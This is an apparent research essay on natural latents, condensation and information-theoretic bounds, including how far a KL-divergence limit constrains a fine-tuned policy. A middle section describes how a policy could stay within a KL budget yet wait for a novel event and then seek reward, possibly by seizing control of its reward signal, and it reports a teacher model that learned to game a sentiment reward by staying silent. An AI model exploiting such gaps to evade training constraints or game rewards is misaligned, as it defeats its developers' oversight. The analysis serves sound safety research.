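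Jan Kirchner works through a small case in *Elementary condensation* (2026). A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two words from that topic. Each word has 2 bits of entropy, of which one is the topic. If one stores each word separately, a question about the first two words means reading 4 bits, although the two words together contain only 3. If one stores the topic once, with all three words as its scope, and stores one further bit for each word, the same question costs 3 bits. A condensation is perfect when every possible question costs exactly the entropy of its answer. (The full definition counts each latent's entropy given the latents with larger scopes, because the clerk always fetches those too.)

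A strongly redundant natural latent is the special case with one shared latent, whose scope includes every observable. Condensation's main result, the objectivity theorem, covers the general case. Given Alice's and Bob's models of the same observables, it bounds the uncertainty that remains about one of Alice's latents when a chosen set of Bob's is known.

The proof rules out Bob's other latents one at a time. Suppose Alice's latent is the species of a tree in a photograph, and Bob has a latent for a cloud. Some patch of the photograph shows part of the tree and no cloud. If that patch reveals the species, then so do the latents Bob uses to explain the patch, which don't include the cloud. A second patch, which avoids Bob's latent for a fence, gives another set of his latents that reveals the species. The latents in both sets also nearly determine the species, by the same inequality as in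 the two-observable theorem. The error is the uncertainty each patch leaves about the species, plus the dependence between the two sets given the latents they share.

Each further patch adds one more error of each kind. If there are k patches and each error is at most δ bits, the total is at most (2k−1)δ. One patch per latent that has to be ruled out is always enough, as Eisenstat explains in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). So the bound grows with the number of latents, not the number of observables. If 20 latents have to be ruled out for a million pixels and δ is 0.001 bits, the bound is 0.039 bits.

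But the number of latents can be enormous. Kirchner notes that the number of possible scopes doubles with every added observable. Three observables allow seven scopes, and 20 allow more than a million. The bound is good only if the model uses few of these scopes.

### When condensation gives good bounds

Eisenstat proposes a set of conditions called almost perfect condensation, under which the theorem gives simple and fairly strong bounds:

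- The model has a limited number of latents.
- Any set of observables that includes more than a certain number, r, from a latent's scope determines that latent to within δ bits.
- Two groups of latents are independent, to within δ bits, given the latents they have in common. (This applies to groups that include, along with each latent, every latent whose scope contains its scope.)

The second condition lies between strong and weak redundancy. If r is zero, a single observable from the scope is enough, as in strong redundancy. If r is two less than the number of observables, the condition is weak redundancy. Values in between suit concepts like the dog, which need many atoms but not nearly all of them.

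If the scopes also differ from one another by enough observables, each of Alice's latents corresponds to one of Bob's. Without that assumption, a small set of Bob's latents determines each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat describes these results informally and has not yet published full statements or proofs.

Eisenstat's example of an almost perfect condensation uses a bag of dice with different unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. The biases are the shared latents, and the scope of a die's bias is the set of observations that include a roll of that die. The conditions hold if each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. Eisenstat calls the example somewhat artificial and asks for better ones.

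Images are harder because learning the rough shape of a tree takes pixels spread over the whole tree, and a thousand pixels from one spot are not as good. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count of observables with a condition on how well they cover the scope. But a large branch causes a further problem. Without pixels from the branch, one has no good idea of the whole tree's shape, so r should be at least the number of tree pixels outside the branch. Yet the theorem can separate the tree's latent from the branch's only if those outside pixels determine the tree's shape on their own, which requires a smaller r. He expects many natural distributions, such as the colours at different points of a scene, not to satisfy the conditions.

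A weaker agreement may still hold in such cases. Eisenstat considers a random walk, which moves one step up or down at random at each moment. One person summarises it by its position at the halfway point, then halfway through each half, and so on. Another person does the same with different points. No position in the first summary matches one in the second, but a few positions from one are enough to estimate a position in the other fairly confidently.

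Demski points out that some distributions have no perfect condensation, even approximately, because observables can depend on one another jointly without doing so in pairs. For example, if three bits must contain an even number of ones, any two are independent, but together they determine the third. If each bit is stored separately, a question about all three takes 3 bits to answer when 2 would be enough. Storing all three as a single latent avoids this, but then a question about one bit takes 2 bits instead of 1.

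Kirchner has computed condensation scores for features from small language models but has not tested the objectivity theorem's prediction that two models that score well contain the same concepts.

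## What a bound in bits says about mistakes and rare events

The theorem limits Carol's uncertainty about the winner of the first batch to at most 0.12 bits once she knows the coin's bias. This is easier to judge as an error rate. The best guess of Y from X is wrong with probability at most H(Y|X)/2, so Carol's best guess would be wrong at most 6% of the time. The more careful bound of 0.058 bits lowers this to 2.9%, and the true error rate is about 1.3%.

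Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, credit the inequality to several groups, including Hellman and Raviv, after whom it is usually named. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of X equals Y with high probability. The inequality shows that it does, and that the function is the best guess of Y given X.

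If the less likely answer to a yes-or-no question Y has probability p, the entropy is at least 2p bits, because the entropy curve lies on or above the straight line from 0 bits at p = 0 to 1 bit at p = 1/2. Averaging over X shows that the best guess of Y from X is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. This bound is tight. If X determines Y in 99% of cases and leaves both answers equally likely in the other 1%, the conditional entropy is 0.01 bits and the best guess is wrong 0.5% of the time.

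Hellman and Raviv's bound, H/2, is vacuous above 2 bits because it exceeds 100%. Sason and Verdú also give a bound that never becomes vacuous, which in bits is 1 − 2^(−H). Hellman and Raviv's bound is tighter than this one below 1 bit, equal to it at 1 bit, and looser above that.

Fano's inequality goes in the opposite direction, from mistakes to bits. If Y has M possible values and the best guess is wrong with probability e, then

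H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e log2(M−1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. A guess that is wrong 1% of the time leaves at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no latent, but it can leave about 10 bits if the latent is 1,000 bits long. So a translation that is nearly always right can still have an error that looks large in bits.

People often use Fano's inequality to show that mistakes are unavoidable, but the bound it gives can be very loose. In the example of the million warning lights, Bob's constant leaves 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the list, which has 2^1,000,000 possible values. Fano's inequality therefore implies an error rate of at least 0.1%, but even the best guess, that no lights are on, is wrong practically every time.

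### What the average hides

Suppose Alice's latent is a million bits long, and Bob's latent determines all of it except in one situation in ten million, when it determines none of it. The conditional entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000, or 0.1 bits. A yes-or-no concept that is a toss-up in one situation out of ten also has a conditional entropy of 0.1 bits.

The bound limits how often large failures occur. If the average is ε bits, at most a fraction ε/b of situations can leave b or more bits undetermined. With an average of 0.1 bits, no more than one situation in ten million can leave a million bits undetermined, which is a strong guarantee for everyday use.

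The bound is much weaker if the feared event is rare. If a kind of situation arises with probability q and is recognisable from X, the average uncertainty within those situations can be as high as ε/q, because the whole error may fall there. For a yes-or-no concept, this limit is vacuous once q is no larger than ε. For example, if emergencies make up one situation in a thousand, a bound of 0.001 bits on the concept "the user would approve of this" allows the translation to be no better than a coin toss in every emergency. The problem would also be hard to notice, since a sample used to estimate ε may contain few emergencies or none.

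Bits also don't measure what is at stake. Knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous can be worth one bit, the same as knowing whether it is brown or tan.

### When the distribution shifts

The guarantee holds for the distribution on which the errors were small. If conditions change, but no combination of values becomes more than c times as likely as before, the conditional entropy grows by at most a factor of c. So does the error rate of the old best guess, because each outcome in which it is wrong has become at most c times as likely. (Sason and Verdú's paper includes the logarithm of the smallest such c among the standard measures of divergence, as the Rényi divergence of order infinity.)

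Carol's coins show how quickly this can weaken a good bound. Six percent of the original coins had a bias within 0.03 of one half. If she moves to a casino that uses only such coins, they become about 17 times as common, and the bound rises from 0.058 to 0.97 bits, which guarantees almost nothing. The true value also rises, from 0.041 to about 0.64 bits.

For the million-bit latent, a factor of 100 raises the conditional entropy from 0.1 to 10 bits, and a factor of ten million raises it to the full million bits. If the new environment includes situations that never occurred before, no finite c exists. An optimiser can cause this kind of shift without any outside change. If the situations where the translation fails score well, a search for high scores will make them common.

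### From KL divergence to probabilities

KL divergence, which the mediation error is based on, needs a different conversion, usually to total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance above by √(KL/2), where KL is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

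Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, so its bound on the error in a probability shrinks more slowly than the error in bits. If one treats the observables as independent given the latent, a mediation error of 0.001 bits allows the probability of an event to be off by as much as 1.9 percentage points. A conditional entropy of 0.001 bits allows a wrong guess at most 0.05% of the time. The constant in Pinsker's inequality can't be improved, because a fair coin and a slightly biased one come arbitrarily close to the bound as the bias shrinks.

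Pinsker's inequality fails in another way when the divergence is large. Its limit on the total variation distance reaches 100% at 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, and Canonne (2022) calls it "totally and utterly useless" beyond that point in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*. He recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which limits the distance to √(1 − e^(−KL)). This limit is always below 100% and is never worse than Pinsker's by more than a factor of √2. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that it becomes the tighter of the two above 1.594 nats, or 2.3 bits.

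| KL divergence | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 0.1 bits | 19% | 26% |
| 1 bit | 59% | 71% |
| 2.9 bits | 100% | 93% |
| 10 bits | 186% | 99.95% |

At 10 bits the second inequality is not vacuous, but 99.95% is hardly reassuring either.

The same conversion works for a language model's unsafe rate, the share of its responses that a judge considers harmful. If the KL divergence between two versions of a model is known for a set of prompts, Pinsker's inequality limits how far their unsafe rates can differ on those prompts, but not on other prompts.

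*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching on the reasoning mode of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters raised the share of its answers that were unsafe from 16.4% to 18.9%. Ruling out a change of that size with Pinsker's inequality would require a divergence below 0.0018 bits for the whole response.

### A budget in bits for a trained policy

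A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the word fragments it writes. Reinforcement learning changes a policy to earn more reward, and developers commonly penalize or limit its KL divergence from the starting policy. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), algorithms for fine-tuning language models still typically include such a penalty or limit, and training without any constraint often produces incoherent text.

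The limit can also serve as a safety measure. If a trusted policy almost never does something terrible, a new policy close enough to it should almost never do it either. A calculation in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) shows how close the new policy must be. Let p be the probability that the trusted policy does the terrible thing at some point, r the same probability for the new policy, and K the total divergence in bits.

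1. Ignore everything except whether the event happens. Discarding detail cannot increase a KL divergence, so K ≥ r log2(r/p) + (1−r) log2((1−r)/(1−p)).
2. The right-hand side is at least r log2(1/p) − h(r), and h(r) is at most 1 bit.
3. Therefore r ≤ (K+1)/log2(1/p).

The bound depends on the probability p only through its logarithm. If the trusted policy does something terrible with a probability of one in a trillion, log2(1/p) is about 40, so a budget of 20 bits allows the new policy to do it with probability 21/40, or about one half. A simple policy reaches this limit by tossing a slightly biased coin at the start, doing the terrible thing on heads, and copying the trusted policy on tails.

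For small budgets the formula in step 3 is loose, because the added 1 outweighs K. Solving the inequality in step 1 directly gives the exact limit, shown here for p = 10^-12:

| Budget K | Limit from (K+1)/log2(1/p) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 2.5% | 0.0042% |
| 0.1 bits | 2.8% | 0.33% |
| 1 bit | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 10 bits | 28% | 27% |
| 20 bits | 53% | 53% |
| 40 bits | vacuous | 100% |

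Even 0.001 bits allows the event to become about 40 million times as likely as before.

This weakness arises because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a policy can make one outcome enormously more likely if it keeps the others close to normal. A limit on the largest ratio is far stricter. If no outcome may become more than 2^20 times as likely, an event with probability one in a trillion can rise to at most about one in a million. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, lies in between. With a chi-squared divergence of 2^20, Gerchinovitz and colleagues' bound limits the same event to about 0.1%.

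### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

So far we have assumed that the new policy stays close to the trusted policy itself. In practice, the trusted policy is usually what people would do, and developers have only a model that predicts this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL limit is much less reliable when it is measured from such a model.

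KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, but a cautious predictor gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence from people to the predictor is only about 0.0014 bits. If a new policy is identical to the predictor, the divergence from the policy to the predictor is zero, but the divergence from the policy to people is infinite because the policy sometimes takes the action that people never take.

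The main theorem is about an ideal predictor that uses every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

1. Pick a simple event that has never happened. For each hypothesis about people, there is a second that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward.
2. The second program is longer than the first by some number of bits, Δ. This is enough to describe the reward, the event and the search for a good plan. Its weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
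3. Both programs have fitted all past data equally well, so no amount of past data has changed their relative weights.
4. The predictor therefore gives at least a share of 2^(−Δ) to reward-seeking after the event. A policy that waits for the event and then seeks reward uses at most Δ bits of its budget, however long it goes on.

More training data helps only as simple events happen for the first time, which leaves the simplest event that has not yet happened more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

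The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is bad, for example because the surest way to get it is to seize control of the reward signal. It also concerns a predictor that nobody can build, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real model. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines, and a second policy was trained to write the teacher's. The teacher earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers capped the teacher's divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits) over the whole 256-token episode.

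The teacher learned to say nothing because, when the student is also silent, the empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward each time. The first few silences used most of the budget, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 29 bits, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching as better in 85% of comparisons with the smaller budget and 89% with the larger.

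A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent in this way, so the policy was probably further from the human data than from the model of that data. The experiment did not test whether high-reward policies are generally simple. Silence was easy to describe for reasons unrelated to its reward.

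They considered limiting total variation distance instead and found it worse. Under that limit, only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy. They proposed a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, it never rates an action as more likely than it is for the trusted person, so a policy close to the predictor is also close to the person. Nobody knew how to approximate such a predictor efficiently. It would also leave the arithmetic of the previous table unchanged. It would exclude actions the person would never take, but a one-in-a-trillion action would still require only about 40 bits.

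*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) later studied the missing direction of the divergence. It analyses how small a learner can keep its divergence from a teacher, measured on the learner's behaviour. When the learner gets feedback only on individual actions, the analysis relies on a bound on the likelihood ratio of whole trajectories, which again limits the largest ratio rather than the average.

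### Totals and averages per token

An error of only 0.001 bits per token adds up to 100 bits over 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. The divergence between two policies over a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, and these can't cancel because they are never negative. A divergence of 100 bits is enough to make an event certain even if its probability under the trusted policy is 10^-30.

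The average per token is the same whether the 100 bits are concentrated in one place or spread evenly. Capping every token at 0.001 bits prevents a sudden switch, but an act that is rare under the trusted policy can still become likely over many tokens. Suppose the trusted policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of the terrible act at each token. The exact limit in the table then allows a chance of about 1 in 24,000. Over 100,000 tokens, the probability that the act happens at least once can reach 98%, compared with one in ten million for the trusted policy.

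The total divergence is therefore the right figure for any failure that only has to happen once. The silent-teacher experiment supports this. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the divergence per token fell, but silences stayed about as frequent with the small budget and became more frequent with the large one. They advise developers to consider total divergence.

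For qualities that depend on typical tokens, such as fluency or the rate of spelling mistakes, the average per token is more informative. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the KL penalty mostly controls these qualities in practice. The penalty keeps sentences natural, but a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead up to exploiting a flaw in its reward.

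The translation theorems involve the same choice. Suppose Alice's latent is a list of a million yes-or-no entries, and 100 bits of uncertainty remain given Bob's. If those bits are 100 independent toss-ups, a translator gets about 50 entries wrong, which is excellent for most purposes. But the chance of getting the whole list right is 2^(−100), so the translation would be useless as a cryptographic key, for example.

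A small total does not always mean few wrong entries, though. If the only unknown is whether Bob's convention swaps yes and no throughout, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, or a millionth of a bit per entry, yet a guess has an even chance of getting every entry wrong. To bound the number of wrong entries, one has to add up the conditional entropy of each entry taken separately. Half that sum is an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes. In this example the sum is a million bits, so the limit is 500,000 mistakes, which is exactly the true average.

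## Exact theorems that have no approximate version

Even a theorem with a large constant gives a good guarantee if the errors are small enough. For example, with a constant of 1771 and an error of a millionth of a bit, the bound is less than 0.002 bits. But some theorems hold when the errors are exactly zero, and no constant makes them hold when the errors are very small.

*Integrity Constraints Revisited* (Kenig and Suciu, 2018) introduces the problem with a matrix example that amounts to a fact about variance. A quantity with zero variance has zero covariance with any other quantity. If its variance is v, its covariance with a quantity of variance 1 can be as large as √v, which is 100 times v when v is 0.0001 and 10,000 times v when v is 0.00000001. The covariance still approaches zero as v does, but no fixed multiple of v bounds it for all v.

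### Two agents who almost agree

Premise 1 of the translation argument requires the two agents to agree exactly on the observables, which real agents will not do. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that even if the KL divergence between the agents' distributions is small and both have nearly perfect natural latents, the latents may not even approximately determine each other.

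In the counterexample, the observables X1 and X2 are strings of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that X2 is a copy of X1, but gives a probability of 2^-50, about one in a quadrillion, to the strings being independent and random. Bob assigns the same two probabilities the other way around.

The KL divergence between the two agents is about 50 bits in either direction, because each gives a probability of 2^-50 to what the other expects. Both also have excellent natural latents:

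- Alice's latent is the string X1. It mediates perfectly, and X1 obviously determines it. X2 determines it too, except in the one case in a quadrillion where a million bits are missing, so the error is 1,000,000 × 2^-50, or about a billionth of a bit.
- Bob's latent is a constant. Each string trivially determines it, and its mediation error is the information that Bob thinks the strings share, which is again about a billionth of a bit.

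Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. If the strings have N bits and the small probability is 2^-M, the divergence is about M bits, the errors are about N/2^M, and the latents differ by N bits. With N set to 2^(M/2), the errors shrink towards zero as M grows, while the gap between the latents grows exponentially with the divergence, so no constant can work.

The two-observable theorem itself still holds. Under Alice's distribution, Bob's constant is a very poor mediator because it leaves a million bits of dependence between the strings. The theorem correctly gives a bound of about a million bits in this case.

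The counterexample also works with a divergence far below 50 bits. Suppose Bob is as before, but Alice now gives matching strings a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence is 0.04 bits in one direction and less in the other. Alice's latent is the shared string if the strings match, and "no match" otherwise. It mediates almost perfectly, and either string alone leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it. But it contains an average of 1,000 bits of information that Bob's constant lacks, and longer strings would raise this number.

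### Possible repairs

One reply is that KL divergence is the wrong measure of closeness. In the original example, Alice is nearly certain that the strings match and Bob is nearly certain that they don't. The total variation distance between their distributions is almost 1, so a theorem that required this distance to be small would not apply to them.

Total variation distance does give a bound on the probability of error. Suppose the agents' distributions are within total variation distance δ, r is the larger of Alice's two redundancy errors in bits, and m is Bob's mediation error in nats. Then the best guess of Alice's latent from Bob's is wrong with probability at most 2δ + 1.5r + √(m/2). This is because two guesses of Alice's latent, one from X1 and one from X2, nearly always agree. They are also nearly independent given Bob's latent, so they can agree that often only if Bob's latent nearly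 determines them.

In the second example, δ is 0.1% and the bound on mistakes is 1.9%. The true rate is 0.1%, because Bob's constant misses something only when the strings match. But the 1,000-bit gap remains, so this repair limits how often the translation fails but not how much it loses when it does. The repair also gives up the additivity of KL divergence, which the graph proofs rely on.

Another reply is that a 50-bit update should be able to change a person's concepts, since it is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row give against a fair coin. And if the same rule governs all future strings, the agents will stop disagreeing once they see the first pair, because a million matching bits would convince Bob and a mismatch would convince Alice. Such disagreements can therefore last only if they concern situations that neither agent has observed.

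A third option is to judge both latents by the environment's true distribution. Premise 1 then holds by definition, and the usual bound applies. If the strings really match, Bob's constant fails the mediation condition. But Bob cannot discover this from his own model, in which the constant looks nearly perfect.

One could also be stricter about which natural latents count. Alice and Bob could both use "the shared string if the strings match, and otherwise 'no match'", which has an error of less than a trillionth of a bit for each of them. But Bob loses only a billionth of a bit by replacing this latent with a constant, so he has almost no reason to keep it under the natural latent conditions.

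*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that a latent that stays natural when the weights in a mixture change is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. Its error for each distribution is at most its error for the mixture divided by that distribution's weight. The theorem only requires that small changes in the weights leave the errors the same to a first approximation. Bob's constant does not qualify, because its mediation error climbs towards a million bits as the weight shifts to matching strings. The "no match" latent has an error of at most 1 bit for any weights.

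The theorem came from asking what the redness of a marker and the redness of a car have in common. A reader of the post suggested a set of pictures, 99% cars and 1% apples. A latent that is natural for this mixture could be little more than the concept of a car, but one that stays natural as the share of apples rises has to describe something they share, such as colour. Dividing the error by the weight still limits what the theorem can guarantee. With a weight of 2^-50, an error of a billionth of a bit becomes about a million bits.

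Wentworth and Lorell's own partial repair is a latent built by resampling. Each agent draws a fresh value for each of the n observables from its own distribution for that observable given the others, and the list of fresh values is the latent. If the KL divergence between the agents' distributions over the observables is D, the divergence between their rules for drawing the latent is at most nD. Each observable contributes the divergence between the agents' conditional distributions for it, which is at most D.

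Wentworth and Lorell call this bound "kinda mediocre" because of the factor n, but that factor can't be improved in general. Suppose Alice is sure that the number of ones among n bits is even, while Bob thinks the bits are independent coin flips. The divergence from Alice's distribution to Bob's is 1 bit. Alice can work out any bit from the others, but Bob still thinks it is a coin flip, so each fresh bit contributes 1 bit and the total is n.

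The bound also says less than the translation argument needs, because it compares the agents' rules and not the information in their latents. In the million-bit example the rules differ by 100 bits, exactly the limit for two observables. But Alice's fresh strings are nearly always copies of the real ones and Bob's are nearly always noise, so the latents still differ by about a million bits. (Resampling was also the basis of a proof about deterministic latents that Wentworth and Lorell withdrew in 2025.)

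### When a constant is guaranteed

Kenig and Suciu's work began with database rules, such as the rule that the postcode determines the town. A designer may declare these rules, but software increasingly learns them from data in which they hold only approximately. Kenig and Suciu therefore ask when an exact implication between such rules becomes an approximate one with a finite factor λ.

Their main positive theorem applies when each assumption is either a functional dependency (some variables determine others) or a conditional independence that involves every variable in the problem. Any exact implication from such assumptions also holds approximately, with a factor of at most n²/4 for n variables. If the conclusion is a functional dependency, the factor is 1.

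For example, if the postcode determines the town and the town determines the region, the postcode determines the region. If a few records break these rules, so that 0.01 bits of uncertainty remain about the town given the postcode and 0.02 bits about the region given the town, then at most 0.03 bits remain about the region given the postcode.

Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, lowered the general factor from n²/4 to n/2. With 100 variables, it falls from 2,500 to 50. Kenig also showed that the factor is always 1 for independences read off a Bayes net by the standard method of finding blocked paths in the graph. This agrees with Wentworth and Lorell's transfer rule, which says that replacing a graph with one it implies adds no error.

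An exact implication that can be proved using only Shannon-type inequalities, as the two-observable theorem can, always has a finite factor. Kenig and Suciu show that for n variables this factor is at most (2^n)!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 2^n. The two-observable theorem has four variables, so this bound is about 21 trillion, while the actual factor is 1. They also give an implication that needs a factor of at least 3, and leave open how large the factor can get.

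### When no constant works

Kenig and Suciu proved that some exact implications have no finite factor. Their example uses a distribution from Kaced and Romashchenko's *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (2012). A machine with two lamps can illustrate this distribution. It has a normal mode and a rare emergency mode, and it flips a fair coin. In normal mode, the green lamp lights on heads and the red lamp never lights. In emergency mode, the red lamp lights on tails and the green lamp never lights.

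The exact theorem has four assumptions:

1. The lamps are independent given the mode.
2. The lamps are independent given the coin.
3. The mode and the coin are independent.
4. The coin and the red lamp are independent given the green lamp.

If all four conditions hold exactly, the lamps are independent of each other. In this machine the first three hold exactly, but the fourth holds only approximately. Given either the mode or the coin's result, one of the lamps is certain to be dark. When the green lamp is dark, the coin has almost certainly landed tails, and if the red lamp is also lit, tails is certain.

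The conclusion is wrong by much more, because the two lamps are never lit together:

| Chance of emergency mode | Total error in the assumptions | Error in the conclusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00029 bits | 0.0098 bits | 34 |
| 0.2% | 0.0000029 bits | 0.0010 bits | 346 |
| 0.02% | 0.000000029 bits | 0.00010 bits | 3,465 |

Each time the emergency mode becomes ten times rarer, the error in the conclusion falls by a factor of ten and the error in the assumptions falls by a factor of a hundred, so the ratio of the first error to the second grows without limit. Kaced and Romashchenko call such inequalities "essentially conditional" because they hold only when their conditions are met exactly.

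A weaker guarantee still holds in this case. The exact theorem follows from an infinite family of inequalities that František Matúš proved in 2007. For any whole number k, they limit the error in this machine's conclusion to δ(k−1)/2 + 1/k bits, where δ is the error in the fourth assumption. Increasing k shrinks the second term but increases the first. In the top row of the table, the best choice is k = 83, which gives a limit of 0.024 bits, about two and a half times the true value. With the best k for each δ, the limit shrinks roughly like √(2δ), as the covariance does in the earlier example.

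Kenig and Suciu generalise this to a broad class of exact implications, those that also hold for limits of possible entropy values. For these, the error in the conclusion is at most λ times the error in the assumptions, plus a small fraction of the total entropy of all the variables. One can make the fraction as small as one likes by accepting a larger λ. For a record of a million bits, bringing the extra term below 1 bit requires a fraction below one millionth, and the theorem does not specify how large λ then has to be.

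Even this fails for other implications. Kaced and Romashchenko give a geometric example in a plane of q² points, where q is prime and all arithmetic wraps around at q. They pick a random non-vertical line and two random points on it, which may coincide. They then pick a random parabola that meets the line at exactly those points, or touches it there if they coincide.

The exact theorem in this case has six assumptions. The two points are independent, both unconditionally and given either the line or the parabola. The line and the parabola are independent given either point. The two points together determine the line. If all six assumptions hold, the line and the parabola are independent unconditionally.

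Four of the assumptions hold exactly. The other two fail only because the points sometimes coincide, and each has an error of (log2 q)/q bits. But the line and the parabola share almost one bit of information, because this line always meets the parabola, while only about half of all lines meet a given parabola. As q increases from 1009 to about a million, each of the two errors falls from 0.01 to 0.00002 bits, while the error in the conclusion rises from 0.999 to 0.999999 bits. The error in the conclusion therefore can't be bounded by the square root of the assumptions' errors, or by any other function that goes to zero as they do.

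This example needs variables with more and more possible values, since there are q² possible lines. An exact implication that holds for every distribution can't fail this way if each variable is limited to a fixed number of values. Entropy changes continuously with the probabilities, so the error in the conclusion must go to zero as the errors in the assumptions do. The tiny-mixtures example also depends on strings that can be arbitrarily long. Concepts with few possible values are therefore safer, although continuity alone doesn't show how small the errors in the assumptions have to be.

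### What two noisy observations have in common

The common information that Péter Gács and János Körner studied in 1973 corresponds to an exact version of the redundancy condition. For a single pair of observations, this common information is the entropy of the largest variable that two people, each seeing one observation, can both compute with certainty.

One can find this variable by linking every two values that can occur together. In the original flower field, the five shortest heights link only to the five reddest colours, and the five tallest only to the five yellowest. If one person computes a label from the height and another computes the same label from the colour, the label must be the same for all linked values, so it can differ only between the two groups. The common information is therefore the species, and its 1 bit equals the mutual information between height and colour.

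Now suppose 1% of plants get a colour picked at random from all ten. Every height can then occur with every colour, so the links join everything into one group and only a constant label remains. The common information drops from 1 bit to zero, while the mutual information falls only to 0.955 bits. *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a LessWrong post, gives the same figures for a single noisy bit. With 10% noise, the mutual information is still 0.714 bits.

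The species remains a good approximate natural latent. If we define it by height, it still mediates perfectly, and knowing the colour leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. The Gács–Körner common information does not reflect this at all, because it depends only on which combinations are possible, not on how often they occur.

The collapse comes from an exact theorem that seems to count against natural latents. Suppose that once either the height or the colour is known, the other reveals nothing more about a latent. If every combination of height and colour is possible, the latent is independent of both. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) proves this using a grid with a row for each height and a column for each colour. Each cell holds the probabilities of the latent's values for that combination. Colour reveals nothing more once the height is known, so all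 cells in a row are the same. For the same reason, all cells in a column are the same. Every cell in the grid is therefore the same, so height and colour reveal nothing about the latent.

Theorems of this kind rely on the intersection property from statistics. Kenig proves that no finite multiple of the errors in its conditions bounds the error in its conclusion, even when every combination of values has positive probability. In the noisy flower field, one condition holds exactly and the other has an error of 0.045 bits, but the observables reveal the full bit of information about the species. This failure helps natural latents, because if the theorem had an approximate version with a small constant, nearly redundant latents would carry almost no information whenever the observables were noisy, and useful approximate natural latents could not exist.

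The consequences are worse for undirected graphs, whose lines have no arrows. Statisticians often build such a graph by joining each pair of variables that are dependent given all the others. They then infer further independences from which variables separate others in the graph. This step uses the intersection property, so if the original independences are only approximate, there is no general guarantee for the inferred ones, by Kenig's result. Wentworth and Lorell's proofs use directed graphs, where the factor is 1.

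Collecting more data does not restore the common information. Suppose one person sees the heights of a long list of plants, another sees their colours, and they want to compute the same long string without talking. With 1% noise, the number of bits per plant on which they can agree still tends to zero as the list grows. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) notes that in Gács and Körner's original setting this holds for any permitted probability of disagreement below 1. More flips of Carol's coin make her two estimates agree better because all the flips depend on one bias, but each plant has its own species, so further plants reveal nothing about it.

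Aaron Wyner's common information, from 1975, measures the least information that a latent must carry about the observables to mediate between them, making them exactly independent given the latent. It changes smoothly with the probabilities, as *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) points out, whereas the Gács–Körner version jumps. For a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner common information is zero, the mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal.

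A follow-up post, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, works out how close a latent can get. For stochastic latents, each redundancy error is the information one observable adds about the latent once the other is known. For any two observables, the two errors sum to the information the latent carries about the pair, minus the mutual information between the observables, plus the mediation error. If a latent mediates exactly, its redundancy errors therefore sum to at least Wyner's common information minus the mutual information.

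The post derives the best possible trade-off between the mediation and redundancy errors for two readings that follow a joint bell curve, such as those from two slightly noisy thermometers. As the correlation approaches 1, no latent can bring the mediation error and both redundancy errors below about 0.21 bits at the same time, although all three can be zero if the readings are identical. Better thermometers give readings that share more information, but the errors get no closer to zero. At a correlation of 0.9999, the readings share about 6 bits, and a latent with all three errors at the minimum would give a translation bound of at least 0.62 bits.

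## The constant in the theorem on deterministic latents

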